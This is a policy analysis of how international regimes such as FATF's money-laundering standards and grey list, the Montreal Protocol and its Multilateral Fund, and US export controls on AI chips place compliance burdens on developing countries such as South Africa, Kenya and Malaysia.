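Under Article VI of the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further inspection duties until they had made progress. Brazil's complaint is that the Additional Protocol adds to the duties of states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states have yet to keep their promise.

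Refusing the protocol does little to speed up disarmament, though, and a country's neighbours lose some assurance in the meantime. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Unlike the countries that refuse the protocol, it accepted, although the five nuclear-weapon states had kept their bombs. A ban on producing new plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons would give inspectors something useful to check in those five states too. Governments have discussed such a treaty since the 1990s but have not begun negotiating its text.

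## Money-laundering rules applied to countries that did not write them

The main international rules on money laundering (making criminal proceeds look legal) come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body in Paris that the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries created in 1989. These rules are not in a treaty, whereas a country under nuclear inspection has signed an agreement that lets the inspectors in. FATF still has only 40 members: 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. But about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its rules, and most had no part in writing them.

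### The 40 Recommendations and their legal status

FATF issued its first 40 Recommendations in 1990, mainly to stop drug dealers from banking their profits. There are still 40, but they now cover far more. A country must criminalize money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It must require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments to a government unit that analyses them. It must also be able to find out who really owns a company. FATF added rules on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and later added others on the financing of weapons of mass destruction and on cryptocurrency businesses.

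The Recommendations aren't binding in international law. In 2005, the United Nations Security Council strongly urged all states to follow them, and some Recommendations repeat duties from binding treaties, but no court or panel can rule that a country has broken a Recommendation.

This informality also has a drawback for weaker countries, because there is no treaty they can refuse to ratify. A country that has signed one trade agreement can decline the next, but when FATF's members agree on a tougher Recommendation, it becomes the standard for everyone.

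Nine regional bodies extend the rules beyond FATF's members. Barbados, for example, belongs to the Caribbean body, which evaluates its members against the same standards. The regional bodies can send delegates to the Plenary, where FATF makes decisions three times a year. But only the 40 members decide, by consensus, whether to list a country or remove it, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). FATF has begun inviting a few non-members as guests, and Barbados, Namibia and Thailand took part under their own flags for the first time in October 2026 (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026).

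### From evaluation to the grey list

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes the evaluation process, which usually takes more than a year. The steps that can follow it take even longer.

1. The visit. About five experts from other governments study the country's laws and records, then spend roughly ten working days there.
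2. Technical ratings. The experts judge whether the country's laws and institutions meet each of the 40 Recommendations. The possible ratings are compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant.
3. Effectiveness ratings. They also judge how well the system works in practice, rating 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country with excellent laws that nobody uses does badly here.
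4. The report. The Plenary discusses the experts' report at least 27 weeks after the visit and decides on the final wording.
5. Referral. Bad enough ratings send the country to a review group. Under the criteria in FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, six low ratings for effectiveness are enough. So are failing grades on three of six core Recommendations, which include those on checking customers and reporting suspicious payments.
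6. Observation. The country normally gets a year to fix the problems before FATF formally reviews it.
7. Listing. If too little changes, the Plenary can put the country on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The government commits to an action plan with deadlines. The black list is for countries with serious gaps that have not done enough to close them.
8. Removal. When the country has completed its plan, experts visit again to check, and the Plenary takes it off the list.

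Canada passed its latest evaluation. According to The Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), it was substantially effective on six of the 11 outcomes and moderately effective on the other five. It was only partially compliant with four Recommendations, so it was far from being grey-listed.

The black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The June 2026 grey list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had 22 names, and FATF removed four in October. None of the remaining 18 is a FATF member in its own right. By October 2024, FATF had publicly named 112 countries and territories, more than half of those that follow its rules, and had removed 85 of them, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit.

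### How banks make a voluntary standard costly

FATF attaches no penalty to the grey list. It doesn't require extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American law doesn't require extra checks on every customer with a link to such a country either.

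A bank in a small country usually can't send dollars abroad by itself. It needs an account with a large foreign bank, called a correspondent, that passes on its payments. If the correspondent handles criminal money, its regulators may fine it heavily. HSBC, for example, paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012, partly for failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from using its accounts.

Suppose a correspondent bank earns $100,000 a year from a bank in Haiti and spends $60,000 checking the Haitian bank's payments. If grey-listing raises the cost of the checks to $120,000, the correspondent will close the account or raise its fees, even if every payment has been honest. If it raises fees, Haitian importers and families who receive money from relatives abroad will probably pay the increase.

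The decision may not involve much human judgement. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks keep country-risk ratings in automated compliance systems and typically update them only when FATF publishes its list. A new rating can lead a bank to monitor an account more closely, lower its limits or suspend it. Access to the financial system is therefore conditional, but private firms control it, so a finance minister has nobody to negotiate with.

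### The European Union's own list

European Union law makes the extra checks compulsory. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries outside the Union. When a customer or payment is linked to one of them, European banks must collect more information, ask where the money came from and get a senior manager's approval for the relationship. A grey-listed country can therefore face checks in Europe that FATF requests only for black-listed countries.

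The European Commission usually follows FATF's list, but in February 2019 it proposed a list of 23 countries and territories, 11 of which FATF had not listed. Those 11 included Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Panama and four US territories, among them Puerto Rico. The United States and Saudi Arabia objected, and in March EU member governments unanimously rejected the proposal, saying that the Commission had not prepared it transparently. The list the Commission adopted in 2020 left out Saudi Arabia and the US territories.

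The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the standard, grey-listed Panama in June 2019 and removed it in October 2023. The European Commission then proposed to take Panama off the EU's high-risk list, but the European Parliament blocked the change in 2024, and Panama stayed on the list until August 2025. Its largest export markets in Europe therefore continued to treat it as high-risk for almost two years after FATF had removed it.

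The European Union can also act when FATF is deadlocked. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members have never agreed to list Russia. In December 2025 the Commission decided to put Russia on the European list.

### What grey-listing does to capital flows

A country may lose foreign investment because its government is becoming weaker or more corrupt, and the same decline may get it grey-listed. Comparing investment before and after listing would therefore overstate how much of the loss the listing caused.

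Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the two in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They collected quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies. Gaps in the data reduced the main analysis to 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed.

They had 2,842 possible control variables, such as American interest rates, credit ratings and combinations of the two, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used lasso, a machine-learning technique that drops variables that add little to a prediction, once to find the variables that predict capital flows and again to find those that predict grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of grey-listing with an ordinary regression that controlled for both sets. The second search matters because a variable with only a modest effect on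 capital flows can still distort the result if it is closely linked to listing.

Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 percent.

The 7.6 percent figure is a share of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year produces about $25 billion a quarter, so it would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter, not $7.6 billion. The estimate is an average over the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. With only one quarter on each side, it falls to 4.8 percent. Grey-listings made up just 0.7 percent of the observations, so a few unusual countries could affect the result. In a simpler analysis in the same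 paper, inflows dropped sharply and then recovered, so the figure shouldn't be treated as a permanent yearly loss.

Other studies have found smaller effects. According to Kida and Paetzold's summary, Robert Kudrle looked at 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and found little systematic effect on cross-border banking. This may be partly because he studied an earlier FATF list of "non-cooperative" places. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined records of international payments from 2004 to 2014 and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, but the number they sent didn't consistently change.

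Lagarda and Verastegui applied a method similar to Kida and Paetzold's to more recent data from 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million a quarter for an economy with an annual GDP of $100 billion. When they tested for a sudden change at the date of publication, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost, probably because banks don't quickly reopen accounts they have closed.

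The newer estimate probably deserves more weight because it draws on more listed countries and a longer period. It is at most about a third of the IMF paper's figure, but still a substantial loss for a country that borrows abroad. Neither paper can fully measure money that moves through informal dealers or cryptocurrencies instead of banks, so the loss to the whole economy may be smaller than the loss to its banks.

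### South Africa from 2021 to 2025

South Africa is the only African member of FATF, and it has large, modern banks. But during Jacob Zuma's presidency, from 2009 to 2018, people close to the government looted state companies, and the agencies that should have prosecuted them became much weaker. The IMF-led evaluation published in October 2021 found shortcomings on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, and all 11 of its effectiveness ratings were moderate or low.

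South Africa used its year of observation to write new laws, and Parliament passed two large packages of amendments in December 2022. The amendments were not enough, because several of the remaining problems concerned how police and prosecutors applied the laws. FATF put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023 with a plan of 22 actions.

The government had to create registers of the people who really own companies and control trusts. It also had to supervise estate agents, lawyers and other businesses that criminals can use to hide money. The hardest items required a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions for complex money laundering and for financing terrorism, because training investigators and bringing a complicated case to court takes years, while a legislature can change a law in months.

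South Africa's 2023 budget gave the prosecuting authority an additional 1.3 billion rand, about $70 million, over three years. The Financial Intelligence Centre, which analyses reports from banks, got another 265 million rand, about $15 million. Some of this money was for corruption cases that the country needed to pursue anyway, but the figures leave out what banks, lawyers and estate agents spent on new checks.

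South Africa had more help at home than most listed countries. Its large banks already shared information with the Financial Intelligence Centre through a joint task force, and business groups agreed to provide prosecutors with forensic expertise. FATF's experts visited in July 2025. In October FATF removed South Africa from its list along with Mozambique, Nigeria and Burkina Faso (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025). South Africa left the European list early in 2026.

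The damage from listing is hard to isolate. Before South Africa was listed, the research firm Intellidex predicted a loss of anywhere from under 1 percent to 3 percent of GDP. The rand fell in the first half of 2023, but the country was also having daily power cuts and a diplomatic row with the United States over Russia.

The additional $85 million or so was about 0.02 percent of South Africa's yearly output and would be about 0.4 percent of Mozambique's. Mozambique would need a smaller system, but with many of the same institutions, and it has far fewer trained accountants and prosecutors to run them.

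A listed country can complete its plan fairly quickly. Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list in October 2024 and left it two years later, after tightening bank supervision, improving access to information on company ownership and bringing more cases. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), removal doesn't guarantee cheaper borrowing or more investment.

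### Whether poor countries gain from the rules

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *The Money Laundry* (2011) that money-laundering rules bring few benefits and high costs, and that the costs fall especially heavily on poor countries. To test whether the rules work, he asked providers around the world for untraceable shell companies, which FATF's standards forbid, and had no difficulty buying them.

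The rules have spread to nearly every country, even if they do little. To explain this, Sharman points to the threat of blacklisting, to networks in which officials from poor countries met their counterparts from rich ones, and to international banks that took such rules as a sign of a safer country. A government could therefore gain by adopting the rules even if they caught nobody. A WealthBriefing review of the book quotes his description of them as "a symbol of what all modern, progressive states must have".

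Development agencies told poor countries that fighting money laundering would help them grow. Williams (2008) had great difficulty finding substantial evidence that money laundering affects growth at all. The rules could still be useful to a poor country, because stolen public money is a serious loss whatever its effect on growth. *Corruption and Anti‐Money‐Laundering Systems* (2009), by Sharman and a colleague, considers how developing countries could use the systems they have built, which its subtitle calls a "luxury good", against corruption.

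The main reply to Sharman is that a gap in one country harms people in others. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, made this case in October 2026 when presenting a report on scam compounds, large fraud operations that often force trafficked workers to cheat people online. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports his figures. Victims have come from more than 100 countries and territories, and losses run to tens of billions of dollars a year. In Thailand, stolen money can leave the financial system within three to five minutes, but victims take an average of 20 hours to realise what has happened. By then the victim's own bank can do little, and recovering the money depends on authorities in the places it has reached.

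This is a good argument for having controls everywhere, but it doesn't show that FATF's package provides them. Myanmar has been on the black list since October 2022, and four years later FATF was still complaining about extensive scams run from there. Thomson also said 84 percent of the effectiveness ratings in the least developed countries (LDCs) were low. That could mean these countries need more help, or that the package doesn't suit them.

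If foreigners get much of the benefit from enforcement, they arguably should pay much of the cost, as they do for nuclear inspections. FATF has no equivalent of the IAEA's safeguards budget. Its members supply evaluators, and the IMF and donors pay for training, but each country has to fund its own investigators and supervisors.

Sharman's experiments also raise doubts about which countries need the most pressure. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), he, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson posed as customers and sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies. Firms in well-known tax havens asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States, which FATF has never grey-listed.

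### Making the poorest countries less likely to be listed

FATF changed its listing criteria in 2024. It now gives priority for review to its own members, most high-income countries, and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion, up from $5 billion (FATF 2024). It won't prioritize a least developed country unless its members agree that the country poses a significant risk, and it can give such a country two years of observation instead of one.

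FATF expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries that it lists in the new round of evaluations. There is hardly any evidence yet to check this forecast against, because the round began only in late 2025 and few of the poorest countries could finish a two-year observation period before 2028. FATF added Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list in 2026. None of them is an LDC, but these listings followed evaluations from the previous round. In February 2025, four months after announcing the changes, FATF listed Laos and Nepal, both LDCs, under the old criteria.

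In October 2026 FATF also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, so they can start with the reforms that matter most. This could save more money than the listing relief, which doesn't exempt a country from any of the 40 Recommendations. A bank can still close an account because of a poor evaluation report, even if FATF hasn't listed the country.

Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research institute, says FATF should also apply higher standards to the international financial centres that still handle much of the world's illicit money. His recommendation appears in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

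The relief for LDCs ends when a country graduates from that category, as most of the TRIPS exemptions do. Bangladesh's financial sector is far larger than $10 billion, so after graduating it would become a priority for review if its ratings were bad enough. The postponement of its graduation to 2029 also gives it three more years of protection from the grey list.

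## The Montreal Protocol: tightening the rules and paying poorer countries' costs

FATF leaves each country to fund its own investigators, even when much of the benefit goes to other countries. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, richer countries pay much of what it costs poorer ones to comply. The treaty has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and they have raised its minimum standard many times.

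The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, break down ozone, as do halons, a group of chemicals used to fight fires.

### The 1987 controls

The original protocol covered five CFCs and three halons. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. For halons, they only had to freeze consumption. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its limit by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals.

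Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and would have kept accumulating. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme at the time, later called the protocol a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. Governments accepted the first cuts because they were modest, then tightened them once they had some experience.

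Article 5 let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year. Its use could grow up to that level in the meantime. Americans were using more than a kilogram each a year. The 1987 version, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* reproduces, promised little money. The parties undertook to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes, which was about as loose as the promise of technical assistance in TRIPS.

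Article 2.11 allows any party to take stricter measures, so the controls are a minimum standard. The European Union, for example, plans to stop using hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later group of refrigerants, by 2050, although the protocol would let it keep using some.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Article 4 was meant to stop countries that stayed out of the protocol from attracting the CFC factories that others were closing. *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019), a consolidated text, shows that parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The article also provided for bans on products that contained the chemicals, which threatened any outsider that exported refrigerators or air-conditioned cars. South Korea, which exported both, joined in 1992.

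The Montreal Protocol itself makes access to trade conditional. Under Article 4.8, the parties can exempt a non-party from the trade restrictions if it submits data showing that it fully complies with the controls. A country can therefore keep its trade by following the rules without joining, which makes the restrictions easier to defend than if they only punished countries for not joining.

Trade restrictions were not enough to bring in China and India. Both had stayed out in 1987, and both could make CFCs for huge home markets where few families yet owned a refrigerator. They wanted money and technology. In London in 1990, the parties agreed on a fund of $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The extra $80 million suggests that the rich countries were at least partly paying for participation they needed.

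### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can tighten the protocol in two ways. An *adjustment* changes the size or timing of cuts for a chemical the protocol already controls. An *amendment* adds a new chemical or a new kind of duty.

Under Article 2.9, the parties must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If that fails, they can pass it with two-thirds of the votes cast, as long as these include a majority of the Article 5 countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive official notice. This departs from the default rule on amending treaties, but countries that join the protocol agree to the procedure in advance. A country that can't accept an adjustment has to withdraw from the whole treaty.

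An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted adjustments and an amendment in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The amendment did not take effect until August 1992, and at first it applied only to the minority of parties that had ratified it.

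The double majority prevents either group from imposing an adjustment alone. Roughly 145 of the 198 parties are developing (Article 5) countries. If every party voted, a two-thirds majority would be 132 votes. Developing countries could reach that by themselves, but they also need a majority of the fifty or so other parties. Those parties would need the support of about 80 developing countries to reach 132.

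The 1987 rule required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, and that majority had to represent at least half of total consumption. The United States, Western Europe and Japan used most of the chemicals, so together they could block any decision, while developing countries had no such protection as a group. *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced the consumption test with the double majority.

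The parties have not needed the voting rule for adjustments. The Ozone Secretariat's draft report of a July 2026 meeting says a vote on a disputed committee seat would be the first time in the protocol's forty years that consensus had failed. The rule probably still affects the bargaining, because each group knows the other can't outvote it.

### From CFCs to HFCs

The table gives the main steps. Where it has two dates, the second is for Article 5 countries.

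| Meeting | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000 instead of only halving or freezing them | Add more CFCs and two solvents; create the fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 | Add methyl bromide (a pesticide) and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) |
| Montreal, 1997 | End most uses of methyl bromide by 2005 and 2015 | Require licences for imports and exports |
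| Beijing, 1999 | Reduce production that developed countries may continue for developing ones | Add bromochloromethane; limit HCFC production |
| Montreal, 2007 | End nearly all HCFC use by 2020 and 2030, about ten years sooner | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | Add HFCs and cut them by 80 to 85 percent |

Developing countries did not have to meet every accelerated deadline. When the richer countries brought their CFC deadline forward to 1996, Article 5 required a separate review before the change could apply to developing countries. The review kept them on the London timetable with a ten-year delay, which gave them until 2010. The longer gap kept CFCs legal and cheap elsewhere, and smugglers brought thousands of tonnes into the United States in the mid-1990s. American customs officers and prosecutors had to pursue the smugglers. The 1997 licensing rule was partly a response to this trade.

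The Kigali Amendment went beyond the protocol's original purpose. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and industry had adopted them because the protocol was eliminating CFCs and HCFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives three timetables. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 percent by 2045. A smaller group, which includes India, Pakistan and the Gulf states, has until 2028 to freeze and until 2047 to cut by 85 percent. Qatar and Kuwait are wealthy, but they argued that substitutes were less proven in very hot climates, and the consensus rule gave them the bargaining power to insist on more time.

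By November 2026, 176 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. The other 22, including Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine, have no duty to reduce HFCs. Article 4.9 treats a country that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical, but the ban on HFC trade with such countries doesn't start until 2033.

As in Drahos's ratchet, each new limit has been the starting point for the next, and the parties have never gone back to an earlier one. But under the Montreal Protocol, the parties raised the minimum in the treaty itself, and developing countries negotiated it as a group rather than one by one.

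### The Multilateral Fund

The London Amendment requires the Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. An incremental cost is what a company or government spends to comply beyond what it would have spent without the protocol. A factory that would have bought new machines anyway can't charge the fund for them. A cost is "agreed" only when the fund's Executive Committee has accepted both the item and the amount.

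The committee has seven members from Article 5 countries and seven from other countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/19* lists the Article 5 members as Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho and Mexico. Decisions need either consensus or the same double majority as adjustments, so the donors cannot set the terms of payment alone. At the World Bank, by contrast, members' votes broadly follow the capital they have put in.

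Developed countries contribute according to the same United Nations scale that the IAEA follows. Since 1991 the fund has approved well over $4 billion for projects in more than 140 countries. China has received the most, largely because it had the most factories to convert.

The treaty also links developing countries' duties to funding. Under Article 5.5, their ability to comply "will depend upon" effective financial cooperation and technology transfer. Under the next paragraphs, a country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the parties that it can't comply because the help was inadequate. The parties must then consider its case, and can't start the non-compliance procedure against it in the meantime. TRIPS has no similar provision, so a developing country that breaches it can't defend itself by showing that the promised help never arrived.

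Funding can also commit a country to more than the treaty minimum. A recipient's agreement with the Executive Committee may set yearly limits below the protocol's, and the committee can reduce later payments if the country exceeds them. Nigeria's funded plan, for example, includes a national ban by 2030 on making equipment that uses HFCs, as Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reports. The protocol requires Nigeria to cut its HFC use by only 10 percent by then. Other countries are paying part of the cost of Nigeria's additional commitment.

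### Which costs a factory can recover

Suppose a Kenyan company makes 100,000 refrigerators a year with an HFC and switches to isobutane, a gas that hardly warms the climate but can catch fire. The factory opened in 2015, and a German firm owns a quarter of the company. The figures are invented, but the costs divide according to the fund's usual rules.

| Item | Cost | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
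| New filling machines, gas sensors and ventilation | $600,000 | Yes |
| Safety training and testing | $100,000 | Yes |
| Dearer parts, minus savings on the gas, in the first year | $150,000 | Yes |
| The same extra costs in later years | $150,000 a year | No |
| A second production line to expand output | $500,000 | No |

The eligible costs add up to $850,000. The fund doesn't pay for the share of a company that belongs to owners from developed countries, so it would deduct a quarter and offer $637,500. The company would have to pay the other $212,500, the full cost of expanding, and any extra running costs after the first year. The company might get less if the committee thinks the project is expensive for the amount of HFC it removes.

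For most developing countries, the fund also doesn't cover HFC production lines installed after 1 January 2020. Without a cut-off date, a company could build a factory with the old technology and then ask donors to pay for replacing it.

The fund covers much of the cost of complying with the protocol, but less of the cost of enforcing it. It helps Kenya's government pay for a national ozone unit, a small office that collects data and manages the projects, and it has paid for customs training and devices that identify gases. But Kenya pays the customs officers' salaries, stores what they seize and prosecutes smugglers. UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, tells national ozone officers in a guide that they are responsible for ensuring compliance.

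### The replenishment of November 2026

The parties set the fund's budget every three years. At a meeting in Kigali that ended on 7 November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is carried over from earlier periods.

The previous package was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), so the total has fallen 28 percent. The $360 million in new money is the smallest amount since the fund's first three years, even before allowing for inflation. The protocol's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported. The agreed sum is little more than half the lower figure.

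The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate, but many delegates said the sum did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Given the large carry-over, the donors can reasonably argue that there is little point in adding money faster than the fund can spend it. By October, the fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries at a total cost of only $174.5 million. But the expensive conversions come later in the timetable. The panel expects that $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion will be needed for 2030 to 2032. If the donors don't raise their contributions by then, some countries will have a good case for invoking Article 5.6 and slowing down.

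### CFC-11 from eastern China

The protocol relies on countries to report their own production and trade. Its secretariat has no inspectors, so the figures omit any factory that a government doesn't know about or doesn't report. Nuclear safeguards had much the same weakness in Iraq.

By 2010 all countries were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, once commonly used to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and his colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Old foam leaks CFC-11, but they thought leaks were unlikely to explain so large an increase. Measurements in Hawaii pointed to a new source in eastern Asia.

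Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted that they used CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The companies were not a random sample, so their answers didn't show how much of the global increase came from China.

Better evidence came in 2019, when Matthew Rigby and colleagues used weather models and measurements from the islands of Jeju, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan, to work out where the polluted air had come from. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody could confidently locate the rest, because much of the world had no monitoring station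 close enough. Illegal production was probably larger than these figures suggest, since most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years.

China inspected foam makers and chemical plants across the country, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted some offenders. It also began improving its laboratories and air monitoring. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had fallen sharply. The parties never formally found China in breach, and it did not lose money from the fund.

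In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. Most of the industry closed, but the payment could not guarantee that nobody would restart production after the inspectors left. China paid for the crackdown. The fund paid for none of the stations that traced the gas, which belonged to scientific networks that the governments of the United States, Japan, South Korea and several other countries were already funding for research.

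Closing the gaps in that network has been slow. At the 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and made no decision. EcoPortal reported that possible hosts were worried about legal liability and control of their data. The parties also face a new discrepancy, as measured emissions of HFC-23 are higher than reported ones. HFC-23 is an industrial by-product that warms the climate more than 14,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The parties responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

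Illegal trade raises a similar difficulty. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* describes a proposal from African countries for better licensing, tools against smuggling and training for customs officers. The parties postponed it until 2027. They have found it easier to agree on paying to convert a factory than on how to check what happens afterwards.

### What made the bargain easier

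The United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), by the economist Scott Barrett, cites official American estimates from the 1980s that put the benefits of acting alone at about $1.4 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, and the cost at about $21 billion. The benefits run far into the future and depend on how one values a life, but they would exceed the cost even if the estimate were ten times too high. Gruber's go-it-alone power requires a stronger party in this position. However, the benefits to the United States more than doubled if other countries joined, which gave it a good reason to help pay their costs.

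Also, a handful of chemical companies in rich countries made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. Governments could count the output of a few large plants much more easily than they could check millions of refrigerators.

Substitutes were available for some uses in 1987, including most spray cans, but not yet for refrigerators. The protocol encouraged companies to invest in alternatives, because they now knew that CFC sales had to fall. Some electronics firms found that they could stop cleaning circuit boards with CFCs. The large chemical companies expected to sell the new refrigerants, and DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

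This created a problem for poorer countries, because the same companies owned the patents and know-how for the substitutes. Article 10A of the protocol promises technology transfer on "fair and most favourable conditions", but the protocol can't force a private company to license its technology. Jayashree Watal, an Indian expert on intellectual property, reported that one owner asked an Indian firm for $25 million for the technology to make HFC-134a, a substitute for CFCs in refrigerators. The fund can pay for patents and designs as incremental costs, but the committee might not accept a price that high. The Indian firm developed its own process instead.

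## US controls on AI chips and the burden on Malaysia

Developing countries negotiated the limits in the Montreal Protocol as a group, and richer countries pay much of the cost. Malaysia has neither advantage when it deals with the United States over AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips. The United States has set the terms of access mainly through its own export law, and Malaysian officials and companies do much of the enforcement.

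### The multilateral minimum

The United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member. Each state must make it illegal to help such groups obtain these weapons or the missiles that carry them. It must also guard its borders, control exports and goods in transit, and punish people who break the rules.

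The resolution leaves the details to each state. It calls for "effective" controls but doesn't list the goods they should cover, and the committee that reviews states' reports can't penalise anyone. It also invites states with the means to help those without.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that dates from 1996, is more specific but not legally binding. Its members agree on lists of weapons and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include some electronics and computers. They promise to control exports of these goods and weapons under their own laws, but each member decides whether to approve a sale. Every member, including Russia, must agree to changes to the lists, so since 2022 the United States and several allies have adopted some new controls outside the arrangement. China and Malaysia aren't members.

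Malaysia carries out Resolution 1540 through its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. It had a particular reason to pass the act, because investigators had discovered in 2003 that a Malaysian factory was making centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme. The act requires permits to export goods on a list that closely follows the European Union's, which includes the Wassenaar goods. Malaysia therefore applies most of the Wassenaar controls without a say in them.

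Resolution 1540 deals with weapons of mass destruction in private hands, and the Wassenaar lists don't bind Malaysia, so neither requires Malaysia to stop a Chinese company from renting AI chips in a Malaysian data centre. American rules on AI chips go well beyond this minimum standard.

### From selling chips to renting them out

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused to grant one. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but American law also covers foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. The law still applies after the first sale, so a Malaysian company may need permission from the US government to transfer a server to someone else.

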